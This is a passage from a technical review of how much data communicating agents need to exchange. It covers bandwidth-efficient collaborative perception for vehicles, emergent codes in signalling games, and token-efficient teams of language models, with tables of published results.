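| 49 KB | 51.0 | 39.1 | 7% |
| 134 KB | 53.5 | 40.7 | 26% |
| 299 KB | 58.5 | 44.5 | 62% |
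| 1.5 MB | 63.5 | 48.8 | 99% |
| 6.4 MB (everything) | 63.7 | 48.9 | 100% |

The team can drop about three quarters of its data with almost no loss in performance. A further cut from 1.5 MB to 134 KB, slightly more than tenfold, removes 10 of the 13.7 points that communication had added. Below 49 KB, performance changes little because hardly any of that gain is left.

With a communication budget of 134 KB or less, the team's AP70 is lower than with no messages. An ideal receiver would ignore a message that made its bounding boxes worse, so the team is below the frontier at these budgets.

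The shape of the trade-off depends on the task. In simulated drone flights, Where2comm cut communication more than a hundredfold, from 374 MB to 3.2 MB, and lost only 0.6 of the 8 points it had gained. On recordings from pairs of cars, *CoST* (2025) also reports cuts of up to a hundredfold with negligible loss.

The best-known claim about Where2comm is that it beat two earlier systems on the simulated OPV2V dataset while sending over 100,000 times less data. At its smallest budget there, about 51 bytes, AP50 was 40.1, compared with 22.7 for an agent alone and 47.1 when everything was sent. Since 51 bytes hold only about 13 of its uncompressed numbers, the 17-point gain suggests that the merging network improves an agent's detections even when almost no data arrives. The score for an agent alone is computed before that network is applied, so comparing against it can't rule this out. A fairer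 baseline would be the full system with empty messages.

The byte counts also leave out the request maps. On DAIR-V2X the grid has about 25,000 cells, so a request map with one 32-bit number per cell would add 100 KB, far more than the smallest messages in the table.

### What a useful message contains

*Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (September 2025) presents RDcomm, a system that starts from a calculation of how small a message could be. The calculation adapts Shannon's rate-distortion function to a receiver that has its own sensors. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) published a later version, *Rate-Distortion Optimized Pragmatic Communication for Collaborative Perception*, at the ICLR conference.

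Let *Y* be the true objects, *X_s* what the sender senses and *X_r* what the receiver senses. The distortion is the extra detection loss when the receiver gets a message instead of all of *X_s*, assuming the best possible detector in both cases. If the distortion may be at most δ, the minimum number of bits is:

```
Rate(δ) = I(Y ; X_s | X_r) − δ
        = H(X_s) − H(X_s | Y) − I(Y ; X_s ; X_r) − δ
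```

*H*(*X_s*) is all the information in the sender's data. The formula subtracts the part unrelated to the objects, then the part about the objects that the receiver already has, and finally the loss the designer is willing to accept.

In the four-target game, one of the sender's 2 bits is irrelevant if the receiver only has to name the correct half. One bit is redundant if the receiver has to name the exact target but can already see which half is correct.

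A message reaches the minimum only if it meets two conditions:

```
H(message | Y) = 0        nothing except facts about the objects
I(message ; X_r) = 0      nothing the receiver's own data reveals
```

Real sensors rarely satisfy either condition exactly. A sender's estimate of a car's position includes sensor error, which isn't a fact about the car, and any two views of the same street share some information. So the formula is best read as a lower limit that a practical code may not reach.

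### Short codes for likely objects

RDcomm replaces each cell's vector with entries from two shared codebooks, a small one for a coarse description and a larger one for the remaining detail. Like Where2comm, it keeps only the cells where the sender's detector is confident.

It then assigns a string of bits to each codebook entry by Huffman coding, a standard method that gives shorter strings to entries with larger weights. The usual weight is how often an entry occurs. RDcomm instead uses the sum of the detector's confidence over all cells where the entry occurs. Suppose an entry for empty road occurs 1,000 times with an average confidence of 0.01, and an entry for the side of a car occurs 50 times with an average confidence of 0.8. Their weights are 10 and 40, so the car entry gets the shorter string although it is twenty times rarer.

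For object detection on OPV2V, this code used 83% less data than fixed-length codes and 30% less than ordinary Huffman coding. Accuracy stayed the same because only the labels of the entries changed. The 30% saving arises because the sender leaves out low-confidence cells, so empty road is common in the maps but rare in the messages. Huffman coding is the best code for single entries if its weights are the entries' frequencies in the messages. Confidence weights approximate those frequencies, so counting the frequencies directly should work at least as well.

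To avoid repeating what the receiver knows, RDcomm uses a handshake:

1. The sender transmits the coarse codes for its confident cells.
2. The receiver compares them with its own features. A network scores each pair, having learned to distinguish two agents' features from the same place from features paired at random. A high score means the receiver probably has the information already.
3. The sender transmits full codes only for the low-scoring cells.

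The score estimates mutual information, and selecting cells by it used 60% less data on OPV2V than selecting them by confidence or lidar coverage. The coarse codes made up only 9% to 11% of the traffic on DAIR-V2X. However, the published formula for total traffic omits the receiver's reply, which the sender needs before it can choose cells in the third step.

### The accuracy lost for each tenfold cut

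The main tests of RDcomm measure detection on the DAIR-V2X and OPV2V datasets, with lidar and with cameras. The baselines include agents working alone, agents that exchange only their final bounding boxes, systems that send complete feature maps (such as V2X-ViT and DiscoNet), and CodeFilling, an earlier system that also sends codebook entries. With lidar, RDcomm outperformed CodeFilling while sending 15 times less data on DAIR-V2X and 54 times less on OPV2V. With cameras, it did so with 13 times less data on DAIR-V2X and 108 times less on OPV2V.

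The paper gives exact scores at three data volumes on DAIR-V2X, using AP30, a lenient measure on which the 4.5-metre car's box could be 2.4 metres out. The loss for each tenfold cut is:

```
(higher AP − lower AP) / log10(larger volume / smaller volume)
```

| Data sent | AP30 | Points lost per tenfold cut, from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 9,054 bits | 82 | – |
| 449 bits | 79 | 2.3 |
| 166 bits | 76 | 6.9 |

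Each step loses three points, but the first cuts communication twentyfold and the second less than threefold. With rounding, either loss could be anywhere from two to four points, but the second step would still lose more per tenfold cut. Where2comm lost an average of 9.4 points of AP50 per tenfold cut between 1.5 MB and 134 KB, and about 14 per tenfold cut between 299 KB and 134 KB.

Where2comm's curve drops at data volumes about a thousand times larger, and much of that gap comes from how the data is encoded. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out compression, so each cell takes 2,048 bits. Their 1.5 MB message contains about 6,000 cells, which would fit into 12 KB at 16 bits per cell.

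RDcomm also labelled map cells as vehicle, road or lane with 4 bits per cell instead of 4,096, and kept 95% of the uncompressed accuracy. The paper compares these 4 bits with a theoretical optimum of about 2, the number needed if four classes are equally likely. Real classes are not equally common, and neighbouring cells usually match, so the true optimum could be far below 2 bits, and RDcomm may be further from it than the comparison suggests.

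### One sender for each place

RDcomm checks for overlap between a sender and a receiver, but two senders may still describe the same car. *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with JigsawComm. Each agent broadcasts a short list of its most useful cells and their scores. All agents compute the same ranking from these lists, and the top-ranked agent for each cell sends its features for that cell, followed by the second-ranked agent if the budget allows. The scores come from a network trained to predict how much the detections change when one agent withholds its map.

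Wang and colleagues count everything an agent broadcasts, including lists, positions and request maps. They used two sets of real recordings, each with four vehicles and roadside units, and volumes are in KB per agent per frame:

| System | V2X-Real: KB | AP50 | AP70 | CooperScene: KB | AP50 | AP70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0 | 52.3 | 42.4 | 0 | 40.7 | 22.5 |
| F-Cooper, complete maps | 20,644 | 55.5 | 36.9 | 18,022 | 57.4 | 21.7 |
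| AttFuse, complete maps | 20,644 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 18,022 | 60.5 | 29.8 |
| Where2comm | 1,335 | 62.3 | 50.2 | 4,474 | 67.1 | 37.6 |
| CodeFilling | 86.2 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 45.4 |
| JigsawComm, features only | 0.26 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 0.22 | 63.0 | 34.4 |
| JigsawComm, features only | 1.10 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 0.96 | 72.6 | 42.0 |
| JigsawComm, features only | 4.35 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 3.78 | 74.6 | 43.0 |
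| Detected boxes only | 0.22 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 0.20 | 73.3 | 47.9 |
| JigsawComm, boxes and features | 2.39 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 2.07 | 79.8 | 48.7 |

In JigsawComm's features-only results, AP50 falls faster on both datasets once the data sent drops below about 1 KB. On V2X-Real, each tenfold cut in data lowers AP50 by 0.8 points above that size and 3.5 points below it. On CooperScene, the losses are 3.4 and 15 points.

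The most surprising row is for detected boxes, where each agent sends only the boxes its own detector found. The format has a fixed meaning, so this isn't learned communication. With about 0.2 KB, it roughly matches the best features-only results at AP50. At AP70 it is clearly worse on V2X-Real and better on CooperScene. Adding learned features raises AP50 by 2.2 and 6.5 points, though some of that may come from JigsawComm's better method of merging boxes. Agents can therefore get most of the AP50 gain from communication without any learned code.

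The table also shows that traffic can depend heavily on how a method encodes its maps of useful cells. CodeFilling's maps take up 70 to 81 KB of its traffic, but they shrank to less than 1 KB when Wang and colleagues encoded them the way JigsawComm encodes its own. RDcomm's large ratios over CodeFilling could also shrink if they include such maps.

Choosing the right sender matters more on some datasets than on others. For places that several agents can see, Wang and colleagues compared using the best observer as the sender with using an observer chosen at random. On V2X-Real, the best observer gave an AP50 of 63.9 and a random one gave 62.3. On CooperScene, the figures were 73.8 and 65.7. The gap is larger there probably because agents more often have very unequal views of the same car.

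In a small simulation in *Reason-to-Transmit* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026), agents that sent a random 10% of their cells scored 0.231, about the same as agents that sent complete maps (0.230). Agents that sent nothing scored 0.145. Learned selection did no better than random selection. RDcomm's published ablations compare its selection rule with other rules but not with random selection, so they don't show how much of its reduction in communication depends on a good rule.

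### When less data gives better detection

F-Cooper sends complete feature maps and finds more objects than an agent working alone, but its AP70 is lower on both datasets. AttFuse sends the same amount of data and outperforms the single agent on every measure, so the problem is how F-Cooper merges the data. It keeps the larger of two values at each location, which can let a neighbour's misplaced feature override a correct one.

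In *WhisperNet* (Chen, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), sending less data seemed to help. Receivers allocated a communication budget among senders and among the numbers in each cell's vector. Adding this allocation halved the traffic and raised AP70 from 83.3 to 85.3 on OPV2V and from 59.1 to 60.4 on DAIR-V2X. Chen and colleagues suggest that the least useful numbers add noise. They don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. In the full system, a further tenfold cut in traffic, from 50% to 5% of the reference volume, lowered AP70 from 87.6 to 85.1 on OPV2V and from 64.8 to 63.9 on DAIR-V2X.

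Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026) report a larger apparent gain in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*. Their agents send a coarse version of the whole map and full detail for about a third of it. On DAIR-V2X this took 1.87 KB and reached an AP70 of 60.4, compared with 58.0 for complete maps of 6.3 MB. Yazgan and colleagues warn against concluding that compression is better than complete sharing, and their results support this. Within their system, more data never lowered the score, which rose from 55.4 with the coarse map alone to 60.5 at 3 KB. The same codebook applied evenly to the whole map scored 52, while their system scored 57.3 even when the areas sent in detail were chosen at random. The gain more likely comes from better training than from sending less data.

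Misalignment is a reason to send less, because if a sender's estimate of its own position is wrong, all its features land in the wrong place on the receiver's map. In Hu and colleagues' drone tests, V2VNet, which sends complete maps, did worse than a drone working alone once the typical position error exceeded 0.4 metres. The receiving networks often can't detect such errors and discard the data.

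Delay lowers accuracy even with a perfect receiver. At the 1.6 megabits per second that CooperScene's designers assume for each link, V2X-ViT's 4.5 MB map takes over 22 seconds to arrive. V2X-ViT's AP50 drops from 70.7 with instant delivery to 41.0, about the same as with no messages. InfoCom, which sends 7.2 KB, scores 58.3 in both cases, so it trails V2X-ViT by 12 points with instant delivery but leads by 17 on this link. JigsawComm also loses no accuracy on this link, scoring 79.8, but it drops to 74.5 when Wang and colleagues replay measured radio speeds, which are often lower.

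Pynadath and Tambe proved that an ideal team can't do worse by sharing all its observations, but their proof assumes that messages arrive instantly. On a slow link, each extra byte delays the whole message, so its data is older when it arrives. Receivers can partly correct for this by predicting how objects have moved in the meantime. In *CoopTrack* (2025), a half-second delay lowered a detection score by 15.3% without this prediction and by 3.8% with it.

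### From detection to driving

None of these curves measures whether a car brakes in time, and AP gives a parked car the same weight as a cyclist about to cross. Safe driving may require far less information than a complete set of bounding boxes, so it could work with smaller messages than full AP requires. But the few objects that vehicles miss when messages shrink might be the hidden ones that communication was meant to reveal, and an average over all objects would barely show the loss. Settling this would require driving tests at several message sizes.

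Scores are also hard to compare across papers. On DAIR-V2X, Where2comm's AP50 with plenty of data is 63.7 in the original paper, 67.4 in Chen and colleagues' tests and 72 in Yazgan and colleagues' tests. The papers use different labels, detection ranges and training, and the gaps between their scores are larger than most of the gains they report.

In most of these experiments, sender and receiver also learn together. RDcomm's agents share codebooks, and Wang and colleagues trained every system with the same type of encoder for all agents. A car from another manufacturer couldn't interpret a string of codebook positions without the same codebook and a network trained to use it, whereas any receiver that knows the format can read detected boxes.

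## Signalling games in which agents invent a code

In a signalling game, a speaker sees an object and sends symbols that have no meaning at first, and a listener has to work out what the object was. The philosopher David Lewis described such games in 1969. The four-target game is a small example. Because these games leave out movement, sensors and most of what makes Traffic Junction hard to analyse, researchers can compute the shortest possible code and measure how far a trained pair's code is from it.

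### A thousand objects

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of neural networks on 1,000 objects. The probability of the *r*-th most common object is proportional to 1/*r*, so the most common appears 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Word frequencies in human languages follow a similar pattern.

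The speaker writes one symbol at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches the limit of 30 symbols. The listener reads the whole message and names an object. Training rewards correct answers regardless of message length.

The best code gives the shortest messages to the commonest objects. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, including the end marker, it works like this:

- The end marker alone is a message of length 1, and it stands for the commonest object.
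- The other 39 symbols, each followed by the end marker, stand for the next 39 objects.
- The remaining 960 objects get messages of length 3.

The average length, weighted by how often each object appears, is 2.29 symbols. The trained speakers averaged 29.40, almost thirteen times as many, and used their longest messages for the most common objects. Human languages do the reverse, which is known as Zipf's law of abbreviation.

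Other alphabets also led to long messages:

| Symbols in alphabet | Best code | Random typing | Trained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

Random typing means choosing symbols at random until the end marker comes up, and discarding any message already in use. Untrained speakers behave in much the same way. With a large alphabet, the end marker rarely comes up, so messages are long even before training. But with five symbols, the average message length is 7.56 for random typing and 26.98 for trained speakers, so training must be lengthening the messages.

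### Why the messages grow

Agents get the same reward for a three-symbol message as for a thirty-symbol one, so they have no incentive to shorten messages, but this doesn't explain why messages get longer during training. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the lengthening to the listener. They fed messages from several codes to 50 untrained listeners and measured how much the listeners' internal states differed between messages. The trained speakers' messages produced the largest differences. Random typing came close only with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, when its messages were also nearly 30 symbols long. Messages that produce clearly different states in a listener are easier to learn to distinguish, so long messages probably help the pair succeed.

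The agents also learned reliably only when there were far more possible messages than objects. Even in the settings that Chaabouni and colleagues chose to analyse, the agents named more than 99% of the objects correctly in an average of only 25 of 48 runs. Some of the extra length may therefore help the pair learn, even if it is unnecessary afterwards.

Human speakers have a reason to be brief because long words take effort. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2025), a review, lists production effort as one of the main pressures on a language, alongside communicative success and learnability. Chaabouni and colleagues imitated this effort with a fixed penalty for each symbol. With 40 symbols and a penalty of 0.5, the average length fell to 7.22, and common objects got shorter messages than rare ones. With 1,000 symbols and a penalty of 1, the code came close to the best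 possible. But fewer runs succeeded as the penalty rose, and with penalties above 1 the researchers could not train a successful pair.

### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

A penalty that starts only once the pair has a working code avoids the collapse into silence that an early penalty can cause. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, made the penalty depend on accuracy:

```
penalty per symbol = accuracy^45 / 10
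```

The length penalty is practically zero at 50% accuracy, about 0.0009 at 90%, and 0.064 at 99%. The pair can therefore use long messages freely until it communicates well, and the penalty shrinks again if shorter messages cause mistakes. LazImpa is named after this "lazy" speaker and an "impatient" listener, which guesses the object after every symbol instead of waiting for the end marker. Training averages the error over all these guesses, so the pair does better if the useful symbols come early.

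The table compares the results with an alphabet of 40. Lengths include the end marker, except for human words, which are measured in letters:

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency | Average length, all objects equal | Informative symbols per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, ordinary listener | 29.91 | 29.6 | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.5 (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 7.22 | – | – |
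| LazImpa | 3.78 | 5.49 | 2.67 |
| Common words in four human languages | 3.55 | 5.46 | – |
| Best code | 2.29 | 2.96 | 1.96 |

All six LazImpa runs stayed accurate, reaching 99% when objects are weighted by how often they appear and averaging more than 97.5% when all 1,000 objects count equally. Chaabouni and colleagues had kept only runs above 99% on the second measure, so LazImpa's shorter messages met a slightly looser accuracy standard for rare objects.

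A symbol counts as informative if replacing it with a random one changes the listener's guess. By this test, only 11% of the symbols in the unpenalised messages were informative, and nearly all of those were at the end. Like Karten and colleagues' test for null messages, this test can miss symbols that duplicate each other. Still, with only about three informative symbols out of thirty, the messages could clearly be much shorter.

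Changing only the speaker or only the listener shortened messages less than changing both. With an impatient listener and no penalty, messages stayed at about 20 symbols. With the accuracy-based penalty and an ordinary listener, they stayed close to 30. The ordinary listener relied on the last few symbols, so shortening a message made it guess wrongly, and the drop in accuracy removed the penalty. Rita and colleagues conclude that both changes are necessary. This holds for their penalty but not for all penalties, since Chaabouni and colleagues cut message length from 29.40 to 7.22 symbols with an ordinary listener and a fixed penalty.

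LazImpa's messages are still 2.53 symbols longer on average than the best code's, with all objects weighted equally. About 1.82 of those symbols are uninformative, and they come mostly at the end of the message. The other 0.71 are there because the speaker uses some symbols much more than others, which leaves short combinations unused.

### Long messages that carry little information

In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that agents communicate hardly more than they need to. In one of their games, the speaker sees an 8-bit number and the listener sees its last *k* bits. The speaker sends one symbol from an alphabet of 1,024, and the listener then has to name the whole number. The speaker could send all 8 bits, but the listener needs only the first 8 − *k*.

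In successful runs, message entropy stayed close to that minimum and rose with each bit hidden from the listener. The same happened in a game where the listener had to sort pictures of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes. The speaker sent little information beyond the class, although the channel could carry 10 bits. Training did not penalise sending more information, and two of the training methods included a small bonus for varied messages to encourage exploration.

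Entropy moved toward the minimum during training, whether it began above or below it. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that extra distinctions are hard to keep up because both agents have to agree on them. The effect was stronger when messages were more like discrete symbols during training. It disappeared when the listener could already see the whole number. The speaker's messages then carried considerable information, but shuffling them didn't affect the listener's answers.

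These results are consistent with the thirty-symbol messages because a message's length and the information it carries are different quantities. The distribution of Chaabouni and colleagues' 1,000 objects has an entropy of about 7.5 bits, so any code that gives each object its own message carries 7.5 bits per message on average, whether the messages have three symbols or thirty. A thirty-symbol message could carry up to about 153 bits, but the speaker uses only 1,000 of the possible messages. The learned code therefore has almost no excess entropy, even though its messages are thirteen times too long.

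Each experiment also held fixed the quantity that the other measured. The thousand-object game requires a different message for every object, so messages can't carry less information without causing errors. In the number game, every message is one symbol, so length can't change. Neither game shows what agents would do if both information and length could vary.

A designer can sometimes remove excess length easily after training. If there are only 1,000 messages, a lookup table at each end can replace each one with a string from the best code, which cuts the average length from 29.40 symbols to 2.29 without changing what the listener learns. Unnecessary information is harder to remove because the designer has to find out which distinctions the listener needs.

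The tendency towards low information isn't a strict rule either. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) compared many kinds of learned codes and found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and entropy. More successful pairs tended to use more information, but the paper describes the link as too loose to count as strict minimisation of entropy. Kharitonov and colleagues had analysed only successful runs, which were about 20% of the total for one of their training methods. So when messages carry no penalty, learners may avoid unneeded distinctions, but they don't reliably keep messages short.

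### Colour words and number words

If there are fewer words than objects, some objects have to share a word, and the best code is the one that loses the least information. Linguists use this idea to explain why human languages divide up colours and numbers as they do. Carlsson's (2022) thesis, *Efficient Communication via Reinforcement Learning*, describes experiments that test whether trained agents arrive at similar divisions. A speaker sees a colour or a number and sends one word, the listener guesses what it was, and both earn a reward based on how good the guess is.

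One measure of the information lost is the listener's average surprise on learning the right answer:

```
loss = − Σ p(s) · S(w|s) · log2 L(s|w)     summed over objects s and words w
```

*p*(*s*) is how often object *s* comes up, *S*(*w*|*s*) is the probability that the speaker uses word *w* for it, and *L*(*s*|*w*) is the probability that the listener guesses *s* after hearing *w*. The frontier is the lowest possible loss for each number of words.

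Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With a single word, the loss is 1.75 bits. With two words, the best system uses one word for the number 1 and the other for everything larger, which reduces the loss to 0.75 bits. Splitting the numbers into {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give a loss of 0.94 bits. With three words, the best system is "one, two, many", with a loss of 0.25 bits, and with four words the loss is zero.

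Carlsson reports that the agents' systems for colours and numbers resemble human ones in efficiency and structure. This is compatible with the finding about long messages, because efficiency here means how well agents use a given number of words, not whether they would choose to use few. Pressure towards a small vocabulary has usually come from the experimental design. In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues note that earlier colour-naming agents reached the theoretical limit only after researchers chose dissimilar colours for the listener to tell apart or added noise to the messages.

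### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Tucker, Levy and colleagues put the pressures into the training objective instead. They distinguish three quantities. Utility is the reward for the task. Informativeness is how well the listener can reconstruct what the speaker observed, whatever the task. Complexity is the mutual information between observations and messages, which is roughly the number of bits that a message needs. Agents are trained to maximise:

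```
λU · utility  −  λI · reconstruction error  −  λC · complexity
```

Their system, VQ-VIB, combines noisy vectors and a KL penalty, as in IMAC, with a shared codebook, as in GVQ. The KL penalty is a proxy for complexity. A separate decoder reconstructs the speaker's observation from the message, and the squared error is a proxy for lost informativeness.

In a navigation test of VQ-VIB, only the speaker can see the target, and it can send just one message, at the start. Raising λC produced simpler codes and left the listener farther from the target. If the target can be anywhere on a flat map, no finite number of bits can always specify its exact position. An ideal speaker with *b* bits could divide the map into 2^*b* equal squares and send the listener to the middle of the right one. Two extra bits would halve the width of each square, and therefore the average distance from the target.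 More bits would always bring the listener closer on average, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Raising λI, which encourages the speaker to send more information, made teams learn faster and reach higher rewards. So a penalty on complexity isn't the only way to help training.

In the colour game, the listener picks the speaker's colour from a pair. The agents had 330 words, one for each colour. Tucker, Levy and colleagues trained them with equal weights on utility and informativeness, then gradually raised λC, so that words merged and the vocabulary shrank. These agents ended up, on average, 0.03 from the theoretical limit for informativeness at a given complexity. Agents trained only for utility ended up 0.11 away, so training on the task alone didn't produce an efficient code in this sense.

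The codes of agents trained with all three pressures also resembled human languages more closely, with a dissimilarity of 0.16 compared with 0.42 for utility alone. The method of comparison may explain part of that gap. Each human language was matched with its nearest artificial code, and gradually raising λC produced codes of many sizes to choose from, whereas training for utility alone produced a narrow range.

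### New tasks and new partners

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* of how a code that suits one task can fail at another. A passenger has only two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is driving straight, the best words are "straight" and "veering". If the driver needs to picture the angle as accurately as possible, each word should cover half the circle.

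The cost of serving both purposes can be worked out. Suppose every angle is equally likely and "straight" covers 20 degrees, centred on straight ahead:

| Words | Information per message | Is the wheel straight? | Which way is it turned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight, veering | 0.31 bits | yes | no |
| left, right | 1 bit | no | yes |
| straight, left, right | 1.25 bits | yes | yes |

The last two columns show whether the driver can answer the question. The code that uses the least information for driving straight works perfectly for that task but doesn't help the driver choose a direction. A code that does both needs four times as much information. The amount of information a team needs to do one task without loss therefore doesn't indicate how much it will need if the task changes.

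Tucker, Shah and colleagues tested this with 25,000 photographs, using a game in which the speaker describes a photograph and the listener picks it out from two candidates. They trained agents on a random fifth of the most common names for the photographs, then tested them on unseen kinds of object. Agents trained on dogs and horses, for example, might have to describe a sheep. The two candidates in training always had different common names, so a code with one word per name would have been enough. As λI increased, the agents' messages became more detailed, and their accuracy on unseen kinds of object rose. In a harder test with 32 candidates, a version of VQ-VIB that combined four codebook entries in each message succeeded about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as two simpler kinds of discrete code.

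More detail helped less when one partner was a simulated English speaker. Tucker and colleagues fitted a translation between the agents' messages and a standard set of vectors for English words. Success rose with informativeness until the agents' messages were about as detailed as the English names, then levelled off, so further detail used more bits without improving communication. The similarity between how the two codes arrange their meanings peaked at the same point and then declined.

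A more basic problem is that agents trained with a single partner may be unable to communicate with others. If two pairs each settle at random on a perfect code for the four-target game, a speaker from one pair and a listener from the other will succeed only 25% of the time on average, the same as with no messages. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a foraging game where two agents must pick up the same item together. The agents sent one of four symbols per step and succeeded more than 95% of the time with their usual partners, but each failed when paired with a copy of itself, because it had learned to understand its partner's symbols and not its own. Any private code can have this problem, whatever the size of its alphabet. The proposed remedies are to train agents in larger groups and to have them sometimes play with themselves.

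Shared context can both shorten messages and make the task easier. In a game from *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2026), the speaker describes a concept, such as blue circles, and the listener selects every object that fits. The game has two versions, and both penalise long messages. In one, the speaker also knows how the other objects differ from those that fit. If they differ only in colour, the speaker can leave out the shape.

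Speakers with this knowledge tended to send messages at least six symbols shorter. Accuracy on new concepts across six sets of objects was 93% to 98% with the knowledge and 79% to 94% without it. The speaker has extra information that reduces what it needs to send, so these gains don't come from a better code for the same problem.

The shorter messages were also much more ambiguous. On a scale where 1 means that every message stands for a single concept, they scored between 0.41 and 0.52, while messages from speakers without the context scored between 0.83 and 0.99. The listener could resolve the ambiguity because it saw the same kind of difference between the objects as the speaker did. A listener that received the same message among other objects would probably often choose wrongly, so using shorter messages depends on both agents continuing to share that context.

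## Teams of language models

Language models don't have to invent a shared language, because even two that have never worked together can exchange English or program code. A penalty on messages therefore can't make them stop communicating before their messages have a shared meaning. Their problem is wordiness. A long message takes processing time for the sender to write and for each receiver to read, so most studies measure communication in tokens or running time.

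Messages also serve a different purpose in language-model teams than in Traffic Junction, where a blind car can learn the other cars' positions only from messages. In most tests of language-model teams, every agent sees the same question, and the agents exchange second opinions, criticism or partial results. A single model could produce all of these alone if it had as many tokens as the team, so it is an alternative to the team that has no equivalent in Traffic Junction.

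### One model with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that an ideal single model can't lose. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can see, and *M* the messages that a team computes from *C*. Then:

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

Processing *C* can't add information about the answer. A model that has *C* could compute *M* and make the same guess as the team. Pynadath and Tambe used similar reasoning to show that an ideal team can't do worse by sharing every observation.

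The argument doesn't apply when agents have private information that no one can pool. It also assumes that the single model makes full use of its context, but real models often miss details in long or noisy text.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. They capped the thinking tokens, which a model uses for reasoning before it answers, at the same total for one model and for each of five team designs. In the chain design, each agent works on one step and passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer, criticise each other and leave the final answer to a third component. Average accuracy, in per cent:

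| Thinking-token cap | One model | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, neither a model nor a team can reason usefully. The teams' lead at this budget may come from text in prompts and final answers, which don't count toward the cap. From 1,000 tokens up, the chain trails the single model by three to four points. Of the teams, the chain is most like the single model because both reason in sequence, so this gap is a fair estimate of how much the team lost by splitting its reasoning into messages.

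The amount of thinking differed even when the caps were equal. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible thinking in the chain as it did alone, and still did worse. Debate had its best results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder of the two question sets. At a cap of 5,000, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single model and 45.5% for a single model prompted to analyse the question at more length.

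Heavily corrupted input also favoured a team. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the chain did better than the single model, though the single model was ahead at 30%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the chain ahead.

### Training agents to be brief

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained two agents to succeed with short conversations. Both agents run the same model, Llama 3 8B. For each question, the program samples several conversations and scores each one:

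```
reward = task score
         − λ1 · (tokens used / most tokens in any sampled conversation)
         + λ2 · readability
```

Readability is high if the original, untrained model finds the text likely. It discourages the agents from drifting into a private shorthand.

Optima has three versions. One trains the model on the best conversations, one trains it on pairs of better and worse messages, and one alternates between the two. Chen and colleagues first prompted the agents to use varied formats, such as lists and JSON, to provide a range of styles to select from during training.

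In the question-answering tasks, each agent sees only part of the source text. In the others, one agent solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. The table shows scores for the alternating version, with tokens in brackets:

| Task | One model | One model, eight votes | Untrained debate | Optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 20.5 (140) | 28.7 (1,053) | 25.9 (544) | 74.2 (55) |
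| HotpotQA | 25.6 (124) | 33.8 (996) | 28.4 (571) | 55.6 (63) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5 (231) | 80.3 (1,829) | 72.5 (515) | 80.4 (247) |
| MATH, harder problems | 23.9 (330) | 35.7 (2,601) | 29.8 (1,518) | 29.3 (488) |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 46.0 (132) | 54.0 (1,056) | 51.5 (517) | 60.2 (57) |

The first two rows measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so learning to answer briefly also raises a model's score. None of the other systems in the table were trained on these tasks. A comparison with a single model trained on the same questions would show how much of the rise from 25.9 to 74.2 came from better communication, but Chen and colleagues don't include one.

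They did retrain all three versions without the token penalty, which is a direct test of whether brevity lowers success. On 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Version | With token penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best conversations | 72.4 (61) | 72.4 (290) |
| Better and worse pairs | 66.1 (36) | 72.9 (183) |
| Alternating | 74.2 (55) | 63.5 (220) |

The penalty made no difference to the score in one version, lowered it by 6.8 points in another and raised it by 10.7 in the third, the alternating version. Removing the penalty on long messages wouldn't make an ideal team worse, so that gain must come from how training went. The best of the six scores came from a team that used 55 tokens, so the results on this task give no evidence that success requires long messages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, removing the penalty changed scores by at most one point but increased token use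 by a factor of 2.7 to 6.3.

A team can also use the tokens it saves to make more attempts. With repeated attempts and a vote, the version trained on pairs scored 84.4% on GSM8K with 1,751 tokens, compared with 80.3% and 1,829 tokens for the untrained single model.

### Mixing words and vectors

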